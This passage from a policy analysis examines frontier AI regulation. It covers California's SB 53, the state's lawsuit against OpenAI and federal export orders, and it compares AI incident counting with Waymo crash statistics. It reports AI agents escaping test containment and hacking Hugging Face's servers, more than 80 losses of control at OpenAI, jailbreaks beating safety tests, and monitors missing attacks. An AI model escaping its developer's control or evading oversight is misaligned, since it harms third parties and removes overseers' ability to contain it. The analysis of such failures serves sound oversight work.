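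The maximum fine is \$3 million if each of the three releases counts as one violation, or \$12 million if each of the twelve missing tiers does. Either amount is small for a company of OpenAI's size, and the publicity and the risk of a court order probably matter more.

### An attack the law did not cover

In the Hugging Face attack, the most serious known failure of an American developer's safeguards, hundreds of agents broke into another company's servers. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the state said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. SB 53 counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A separate category covers models that deceive their developer to get around controls, but only where this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The attack evidently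 met neither definition.

OpenAI did notify the EU of the same attack. The European code requires reports of serious cybersecurity breaches even if nobody is hurt. Both sets of rules require incident reports, but what OpenAI had to report to each regulator depended on how the rules defined an incident.

On 16 November, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco under older state laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, failed to follow its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that it could not contain its models. According to the complaint, the attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. OpenAI also admitted to the attorney general's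 office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the suit singles out the company over a problem that every major laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He added that OpenAI had since published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. California wants a court to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from the conduct.

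No court has yet tested these allegations. But the state seeks remedies that go well beyond SB 53's fines, and its suit treats safety promises as statements to customers that can be misleading. A developer can therefore face liability for a public promise even where no AI law covers it. The figure of 80 incidents came from an investigation, and the Attorney General complains that OpenAI refused to give details of the full set. With a wider definition, SB 53 would have required the company to report such incidents as they happened.

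### Trust, verification and adequacy

The case for California's approach rests on uncertainty. According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, governments may lock in rules that do not work if they act early, or leave people exposed if they wait. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence in the meantime. It relies on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the results, while public bodies check their claims. An expert group first set out this idea in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025).

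Several contributors to the Carnegie report have since moved to organisations with a stake in the law. One writer now works at Anthropic, another works at the state office that receives incident reports, and a member of the advisory group works at OpenAI. Carnegie discloses these affiliations. Readers may want to know about them when the report recommends trusting companies, though the affiliations do not make its reasoning wrong.

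A year after the law passed, Carnegie still considers basic questions open, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. It wants California to improve its ability to evaluate models, get enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research. The public has no official incident figures for judging the law's first year because the state's annual summaries don't start until 2027. Those summaries will contain only anonymised totals.

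Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law requires companies to keep their commitments, but nobody systematically checks that they do, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The first year largely supports this argument, as two problems came to light without a state inspection. A watchdog found the missing tiers by reading public documents, and Hugging Face discovered the attack.

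Even with better verification, an auditor could confirm that a company followed its framework perfectly when the company's safeguards were too weak. Moses (2026) observes in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that California law sets no substantive standard that a frontier model must meet before release. New York's original ban would have set such a standard, but it would have left judges to decide what risk is unreasonable.

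Defenders of the state laws think it would be premature to require safeguards to meet a measured level of performance. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls compulsory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a good argument against prescribing particular safeguards, but a weaker one against requiring them to perform at a certain level.

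Moses describes two new California laws on AI auditing. One creates a voluntary system of state-approved auditors, with criteria due by May 2027, and the other requires AI auditors to register from 2029. Neither requires developers to hire an auditor, but a company sued over AI harm can cite an audit as relevant evidence.

On 18 November Governor Gavin Newsom proposed going much further. Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the state would set baseline standards and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. It could also order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI to design its own successors. The cap would be an outcome measure if the state can find a way to measure that use, but METR and Anthropic struggled to agree on how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research,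 even with access to internal data. The legislature has yet to act on these recommendations.

In August, OpenAI also asked California to amend SB 53 to "expand safeguards", according to *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026). A company that has just taken on costly monitoring has a commercial reason to want its rivals to do the same, though the request may also be sincere.

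### What the state laws changed

California's law has three main triggers: a set date, a model release and an incident. Developers responded to the date by publishing compliance frameworks, although OpenAI's came almost five months later. They responded less consistently to the release trigger, since OpenAI issued system cards for its new models but left out the tiers. The incident trigger did not apply to the year's largest incident.

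The visible burden on companies was light, since they mainly wrote documents. No developer is known to have delayed or withheld a model because of SB 53. The internal-use assessments might have had more effect, because they require a company to consider risks before release, which is when OpenAI's safeguards failed. But OpenAI had that duty in July and still left the Hugging Face test unmonitored.

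SB 53 covers almost every leading American developer, so comparing companies under the law with companies outside it is nearly impossible. But two frameworks can be compared within OpenAI. When OpenAI tested Astra, it applied the Preparedness Framework, which it had written for its own purposes, and acted on the result. It published no ratings under the document it had written for regulators. So far, the framework its staff were used to working with has affected OpenAI's decisions more than the one its lawyers needed. SB 53 can enforce either, but it is more likely to change behaviour if companies submit the framework they use.

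### Two models withdrawn in June

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. This was the federal government's most forceful step, and it had little to do with frameworks. The order used export controls, which normally restrict the sale of sensitive goods and technology abroad. Export controls can also treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the order applied to foreign users in the country too.

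Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The order concerned foreigners, but a company that cannot establish its users' nationality can be sure of complying only by shutting out all its customers, so the withdrawal was worldwide. The law firm advises developers to consider whether they need controls to establish nationality.

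The department lifted the restrictions in a letter dated 30 June, writing that a licence was "no longer required" (quoted in Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Anthropic restored access the next day.

Officials gave only general reasons for the restrictions. Commerce cited national security, and EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026) refers to concerns about the models' security capabilities. The department did not publish a test score, a capability threshold or a required level of protection. Accounts of the reversal are also vague. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* attributes it to extra safeguards. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests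 (Bove, 2026). Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* notes that it was not immediately clear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

In one change visible to customers, Fable 5 would hand some routine tasks, including coding and debugging, to an older model, Opus 4.8, according to RANE (2026). This suggests the returning safeguards blocked a fair amount of harmless work. Without a published target, outsiders cannot tell whether the safeguards also stopped enough harmful work, or whether weaker ones would have satisfied the department.

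Capability seems to have prompted the order, but a rival could not have learned the capability limit from it. An if-then commitment gives a developer time to prepare safeguards, as Anthropic did before it released Claude Opus 4. If the limit is unpublished, a developer can only guess what it is or ask officials in advance.

Federal policy may be heading that way. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, also from June, told a group led by the National Security Agency to design a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to models up to 30 days before release. De Mooy (2026) calls the framework secretive in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October 2026 analysis in the legal publication Lawfare argues that such requests and orders amount to a licensing system in practice,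 although the executive order disclaims any licensing requirement.

Discretion lets officials act on threats they cannot reveal and respond to dangers that nobody had written a threshold for. It also avoids publishing a test that could show attackers which abilities matter most. The main disadvantage is that nobody can tell whether similar models get similar treatment. Officials could be lenient with a company they like or harsh with one that has criticised them, and the public record would look much the same. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wants a process set by statute that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

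### The Joint Commitment

In late September, after the Hugging Face attack, Trump met the heads of leading AI companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, it covers controls to monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, staff with enough authority to keep models from hacking other systems, outside evaluation, and a board committee to review progress. Trump called the pledge "morally binding," but the White House announced no way to enforce it.

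The pledge had no dates until December, when the companies accepted the deadlines listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance.

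All five are process obligations. The internal standards could contain outcome measures, such as a maximum time to shut down a model, but each company writes its own standards. The companies must hire auditors by a set date, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), a commentary from the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the commitment a positive step towards self-regulation that leaves other questions unanswered. The commitment goes beyond California's law in one respect, because SB 53 does not require developers to hire an auditor. It may also carry more legal weight than its signatories expect. California's suit against OpenAI shows that a state may treat a public safety assurance as misleading if the company's conduct does not match it.

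### What the federal actions changed

The June order led Anthropic to withdraw two models it was already selling. Anthropic is unlikely to have done this for its own reasons, because it lost 18 days of sales and upset customers worldwide while other developers kept selling their models. No process obligation or published threshold in the United States has such clear evidence of an effect on a release.

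It is much harder to say whether the order made anyone safer. The trigger is unknown, so outsiders cannot check whether officials acted when it was met or would act again for an equally capable model from another company. The added safeguards may have reduced the risk, but the government has released no before-and-after measurements. The limited release of GPT-5.6 is weaker evidence of federal influence, since OpenAI had its own reasons to be careful with a model it rated High for cybersecurity.

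The first test of the Joint Commitment comes on 31 December. Anthropic and OpenAI will have little to change, because Anthropic already commissions outside reviews and OpenAI's board already has a safety committee. Any change should be easier to see at Nvidia or Meta. Microsoft and Amazon are a rough comparison because they did not sign. If they also appoint safety auditors over the winter, the cause is more likely to be pressure from customers, investors or the summer's incidents than the Joint Commitment.

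## Counting incidents: driverless cars and frontier models

No frontier AI law in Europe or the United States limits how often a model may cause harm, and nobody publishes a figure that could be used to set such a limit. Driverless cars are much closer to having such a figure, because companies must report crashes, at least one company publishes how far its cars have driven, and human drivers provide a standard of comparison.

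### Building a crash rate

The count of crashes comes from a process obligation. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes that involve automated driving. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) defines a crash as a physical impact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. NHTSA publishes the reports and checks police records, news stories and complaints for crashes that companies left out.

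Exposure is the number of miles driven. NHTSA does not require companies to report mileage. In 2026 it declined to add that requirement, explaining that its order is an early-warning system for defects and was not designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons. The best-known crash rate therefore depends on mileage that the robotaxi company Waymo publishes voluntarily. Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026.

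The human benchmark takes the most work. Waymo's researchers start with police crash records and state estimates of miles driven, and keep only the data for passenger vehicles on the kinds of road Waymo uses, in the areas where it operates. They give more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most. Matching locations matters because the human injury-crash rate is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix. They also raise the human injury-crash rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police.

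| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Air bag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Waymo's cars had about 182 injury crashes over a distance in which average human drivers would have had about 1,023, a reduction of about 82%. Waymo computed these figures itself, using methods its staff published in peer-reviewed papers such as *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues). Anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation. The human figure includes an allowance for unreported crashes, without which the reduction would be roughly 74%.

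An outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found a smaller but still large difference. It analysed about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than for human drivers, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). Waymo's rate was higher than the human rate in Austin, one of the four cities studied.

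This is a good outcome measure, but no duty depends on it. Waymo does not have to stop driving if the rate passes some limit, and the company says the comparison is not meant to establish what is safe enough. Waymo decides that before each software release, using a safety case.

### Why California closed its freeways to Waymo

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Six days earlier, three of the cars had driven into an active construction closure on Route 101 (Associated Press, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). In a separate incident, a car appeared to try to get around highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. Waymo said the Route 101 incident caused no injuries or collisions (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

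The DMV objected mainly to the repetition. Waymo's cars entered construction zones in May, and restrictions and corrective measures followed. In June the company recalled more than 3,800 cars to fix their software after at least 13 such entries, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026). When cars entered construction zones again in November, the DMV found an "imminent hazard to public safety". KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the ban will last until Waymo shows it has corrected the problem.

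Waymo's crash rate could not have revealed this hazard. The comparison covers only surface streets, because Waymo has driven too few freeway miles for a separate freeway comparison. The crash count also excludes near misses, such as a car speeding past road workers without hitting anyone. A regulator relying only on an injury limit would have seen a company 82% better than the benchmark and had no reason to act.

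The timing leaves little doubt that the DMV's order led Waymo to stop using freeways in other states as well, which California could not require. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company had been driving on freeways in five of its 13 operating areas. Giving up those routes was a real burden. The DMV had no numerical trigger for the order and acted because it judged that the incidents had gone on too long.

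It is less certain whether the ban made the public safer. Passengers who would have taken a Waymo on the freeway may now go with a human driver, and nobody has published figures showing which is safer there. The DMV's best argument is that Waymo had already tried and failed to fix a known fault. A car with a good average safety record over millions of miles can still endanger road crews if it reliably makes the same mistake near them.

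### What the same measure would need for AI models

| Ingredient | Driverless cars | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of an incident | Physical impact with actual or alleged harm | Varies between laws and databases |
| Exposure | Miles driven | Conversations, users or hours of agent work, mostly unpublished |
| Duty to report | Federal order, with public data | A few laws, with mostly confidential reports |
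| Baseline | Human drivers in the same areas | None for most harms |

Definitions of an AI incident differ in whether they require actual harm. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), the AI Incident Database, a public archive, includes events that nearly caused harm. The definitions used by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the EU AI Act require actual harm, and California's mostly does too.

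Sidhu and colleagues also ask when one incident ends and the next begins. This is usually obvious for a car crash, but the attack on Hugging Face could count as one incident, or as hundreds if each agent counts separately. Any limit on the number of incidents would need a rule for counting them, or companies would count in their own favour.

Exposure is even harder to measure, because most questions to a chatbot involve no risk of a biological attack, whereas every mile of city driving involves some risk of a crash. Dividing attacks by all queries would produce a tiny rate that fell whenever more people asked for recipes. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines exposure as the opportunity for a particular harm to occur. For self-harm, exposure includes only conversations in which someone seeks support about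 it. Developers could count these conversations fairly directly, but outsiders have to estimate their number.

Some jurisdictions require incident reporting, but the requirements cover little. Mengesha and colleagues point out that neither the EU nor California requires officials to publish individual incident reports. Officials also need the means to investigate the reports they receive. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* notes that running a mandatory reporting system for US cyber incidents could cost billions of dollars over ten years.

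A baseline would show what would have happened without AI. Someone who gets bad advice from a chatbot might have found worse advice on a forum, or might have called a trained counsellor. Researchers could at least use figures from before chatbots existed for common harms such as fraud, but past figures don't help with a catastrophe that has never happened.

### What the published counts show

Without compulsory public reports, most published figures come from news stories. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives the two main series. The AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55%. The OECD monitor's monthly count peaked at 435 in January 2026. Human editors review each entry in the AI Incident Database, while the OECD uses software to collect stories in many languages. This difference largely explains why the OECD's monthly figure can exceed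 the database's yearly figure.

Neither series counts harmed people. Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD monitor for American cases involving chatbots and self-harm in 2025 and found 77 matches, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general articles. In the AI Incident Database, by contrast, the twelve matching entries for that year represented somewhere between 10,000 and 110,000 instances, because a few of them summarised harm to large groups.

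The totals are also a product of how hard people look. Three quantities determine the number of recorded incidents:

$$\text{recorded incidents} = \text{exposure} \times \text{harm per use} \times \text{share reported}$$

Suppose, using invented figures, that people use a system 10 million times in a year, one use in 10,000 causes harm, and 5% of the harms reach a database. The system causes 1,000 harms, and the database records 50. The next year, use doubles, the rate of harm per use halves, and journalists take more interest, so 15% of harms reach the database. The system still causes 1,000 harms, but the database records 150. A reader who saw only the database would conclude that the danger had tripled.

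*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) describes an attempt to correct for this by combining the incident records with estimates of exposure, a correction for late reports, and Google search trends as a measure of public attention. Correcting for attention is risky because people also pay more attention to a danger when it gets worse. A model that treated all the extra attention as noise would miss part of the real increase in danger.

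The published counts therefore show that more incidents involving AI are reported now than a few years ago, but not whether a given use of AI has become more dangerous. They provide almost no evidence about catastrophic risk.

### Penalties and silence

Reporting can also fall while harm stays the same, particularly if each report costs the company money. Suppose a regulator fines a developer an amount $F$ for each incident. If the developer hides one, outsiders discover it with probability $q$, and the developer then pays the fine plus a penalty $P$ for concealment. Honesty is the cheaper policy only if

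$$q(F + P) > F, \quad \text{or} \quad P > F\,\frac{1-q}{q}$$

A crash on a public street usually has witnesses, and often a police report. If the probability $q$ that a concealed crash is discovered is 0.8, a concealment penalty equal to a quarter of the fine is enough. An AI agent that escapes its test environment may leave evidence only in the developer's own logs. If $q$ is 0.1 for such an incident, the penalty has to be more than nine times the fine.

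Even a large penalty works only on incidents that the company knows about. A developer can avoid that knowledge by monitoring less, while a rival that monitors everything will report more incidents and look worse. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38% of incidents, so even companies that monitor their systems miss a lot. A regulator that wants an accurate count would do better to penalise late reports and missing logs than the incidents themselves, at least until it can detect incidents independently. The outcome measure would then depend on a process obligation to monitor.

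### Three hundred clean years

Even perfect reporting would not measure the risk of a disaster that has not happened yet. The rule of thumb for aircraft failures applies here too. If each trial has an independent probability $p$ of disaster, the 95% upper limit on $p$ after $n$ clean trials is the value that makes such a record only 5% likely:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad \Rightarrow \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

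The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Waymo's cars, for example, had no crashes with a serious injury or death in three of the five areas.

| Area | Miles driven (millions) | 95% upper limit on Waymo's rate, per million miles | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

Waymo lists all three as a 100% reduction. The evidence is strong in Los Angeles, but the cars have driven so little in Atlanta that their true rate there could still be higher than human drivers'. Waymo does not yet publish a separate comparison for deaths because it has too few miles.

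For frontier AI, the natural trial is a *developer-year*, one company operating its models for one year. Showing that the yearly risk of catastrophe is below 1 in 100 takes about 300 developer-years without a catastrophe. Ten developers would need 30 years to show this, and 3,000 years to show that the risk is below 1 in 10,000.

A short clean record rules out very little. Three years without a catastrophe at ten developers would exclude only a yearly risk above about 1 in 10 for each developer. If each developer's true risk were 5% a year, there would be about a one in five chance that none of them had a catastrophe in three years.

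These figures assume that the trials are independent and carry the same risk, and neither assumption holds for frontier models. Developers replace their models every few months, usually with more capable ones. Years of safe experience with models that could not plan a cyberattack are weak evidence about a model that can. If we count only the current model's record, four months without a catastrophe exclude only rates above nine catastrophes a year.

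Different developers' models can also share an undiscovered flaw, like two aircraft computers with the same software fault. In the extreme case where all the models fail together or not at all, ten developers provide one trial a year instead of ten, so the 300 trials take 300 years.

Waymo also changes its software, and its published rate combines all releases. But injury crashes are common enough that the company could measure a new release's rate fairly quickly. Over 10 million miles, human drivers would have about 38 injury crashes and Waymo's cars, at their present rate, about seven. Its cars drive millions of miles a week, so a serious deterioration would show up within weeks.

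### Near misses

Near misses happen more often than disasters, so they could provide that kind of quick feedback. Sidhu and colleagues report that mature high-risk industries track them systematically, but that AI has no widely adopted system for doing so. NHTSA declined to collect near misses for driverless cars because of the extra work for companies.

The construction-zone entries were near misses, and at least 13 of them by June revealed a fault that appeared again in November. They predicted more near misses rather than injuries, since Waymo reported no injuries on Route 101. The DMV acted on the reasonable assumption that a car among road workers will eventually hit one, but it had no statistics linking construction-zone entries to injuries.

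Crash data allow a rough test of whether minor events predict serious ones, and the results are mixed. Waymo does better than human drivers on both minor and serious crashes overall. In Austin, however, the outside study found more police-reportable crashes than among human drivers, while Waymo reports 84% fewer injury crashes and no serious ones. The two studies cover different periods, which may explain part of the conflict. The results also vary by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark between vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. A total made up mostly of minor rear-end crashes would therefore be a poor guide to safety at intersections.

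NHTSA reached a similar view after reviewing thousands of reports, and stopped requiring reports of many minor collisions because "fender benders" were less likely to reveal anything it could act on. A near miss is much more useful when it shares a cause with the feared disaster than when it is just a smaller accident.

By that standard, escapes from test environments are a promising measure for frontier models. OpenAI has admitted to more than 80 losses of control, enough for a count to be useful, and many catastrophe scenarios require an AI system that nobody can contain. A developer could divide the number of escapes by hours of agent work and compare each new model with the last. Nobody has yet shown that this rate predicts serious harm, and it would not measure people's misuse of a model that stays under its developer's control.

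### Safeguard failures

Researchers can estimate how often safeguards fail even when no harm has occurred. Mengesha and colleagues estimated this rate for American users who turned to chatbots about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They counted a conversation as a failure if the chatbot encouraged self-harm or did not discourage it.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million |
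| Conversations with a failure | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Failure rate | 60% | 33% |

The number of failures rose by about two thirds while the rate fell by nearly half. Readers need both figures to see that the safeguards improved and that 1.6 million more conversations went badly.

The estimates are rough because they apply OpenAI's test results to every company's chatbots. OpenAI also ran those tests on deliberately challenging conversations, so the true failure rates were probably lower. The paper gives a 59% probability that exposure rose while harm per conversation fell, and a 32% probability that the data cannot support any classification.

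They also provide no good evidence that failures predict injuries. Individual cases in the AI Incident Database rose from two to six as the failure rate fell. Greater use and more news coverage could easily account for the rise, and there are too few cases to rule out a real link. To find one, researchers would need to know what happened to people after the conversations, which neither the companies nor the databases report.

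For deliberate misuse, the failure rate depends heavily on who is attacking. The *AI Index* notes that several frontier models earned good ratings on a standard safety test, but every model tested did worse when the testers used jailbreaks. Real attackers hide their intentions, and their failed attempts mostly go unreported. Mengesha and colleagues tried to apply their method to AI-assisted cyberattacks but had to leave the trend unclassified. A developer can count the attempts its monitors recognise, but it most needs to know about those they miss.
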